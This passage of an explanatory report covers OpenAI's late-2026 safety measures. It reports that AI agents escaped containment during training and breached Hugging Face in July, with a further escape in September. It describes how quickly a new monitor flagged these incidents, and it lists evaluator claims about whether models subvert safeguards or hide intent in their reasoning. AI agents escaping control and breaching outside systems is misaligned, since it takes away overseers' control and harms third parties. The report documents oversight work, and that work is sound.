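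An employee's warning is weaker evidence than an actual attack, so OpenAI's different response to the two doesn't prove that publicity was the cause. But the executives cited a release schedule, which had no bearing on whether the monitoring was adequate. Most likely, the attack changed minds about the danger, and its visibility made OpenAI more willing to act on it despite the drawbacks.

Some former employees thought the change was still too small. David Robinson, who had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen safety reports for 12 model launches, resigned and published his reasons on 3 October. The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* reports that he wanted safeguards more like those of nuclear power and aviation. He criticised OpenAI for releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems appear, the method that optimists about gradual progress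 rely on.

### What OpenAI had done by December

OpenAI carried out important parts of the proposal. By 30 October it was monitoring all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack, the new monitor raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This was a fairly easy test, because OpenAI built the monitor after the attack and knew what to look for. The September escape was a better test. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, although containment had already failed.

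In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and considered it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. It also said its safety advisers "may" review its decisions about whether a model's protections are sufficient, with oversight from the board's committee. That sounds less strict than giving three executives vetoes, but OpenAI did not say in that passage that it had removed the vetoes.

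OpenAI had weakened the promise about outside evaluators. Its November agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are short pilots. Apollo is to assess four claims:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards
- strong tests do not provoke them to do so
- they have not tried to do so while OpenAI was using them internally
- their reasoning would reveal it if they did

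A safety case needs these claims, and outside evaluators will examine them. But according to Mowshowitz, the evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Transluce will see safety case documents during its six-week assessment, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge.

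Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October also thought it was retreating from the pledge. They had been closely involved with METR's investigation, and said the new terms made it easy for OpenAI to hide things. OpenAI says in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* that they broke its rules on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising concerns. Whatever the reason, the dismissals may discourage other staff from sharing information with outside assessors, who rely partly on talking to employees.

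OpenAI next proposed to extend its approach to the whole industry. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed shared thresholds of ability, which developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were sufficient. They would measure ability partly by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text:

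perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. If p is always 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely options. A better predictor has a lower perplexity. OpenAI also wants to use other evaluations, which seems necessary because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text.

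At the first threshold, developers would have to show they can still monitor their models. Brockman expects more advanced models to do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which may make monitoring harder. A safety case that relies on readable chains of thought would then lose some of its evidence as the models became more dangerous.

It is not clear that anyone has copied the proposal. In September, Altman hoped that other companies would build on OpenAI's safety cases, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body for early 2027. But at the end of November, OpenAI wrote that it was still making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards.
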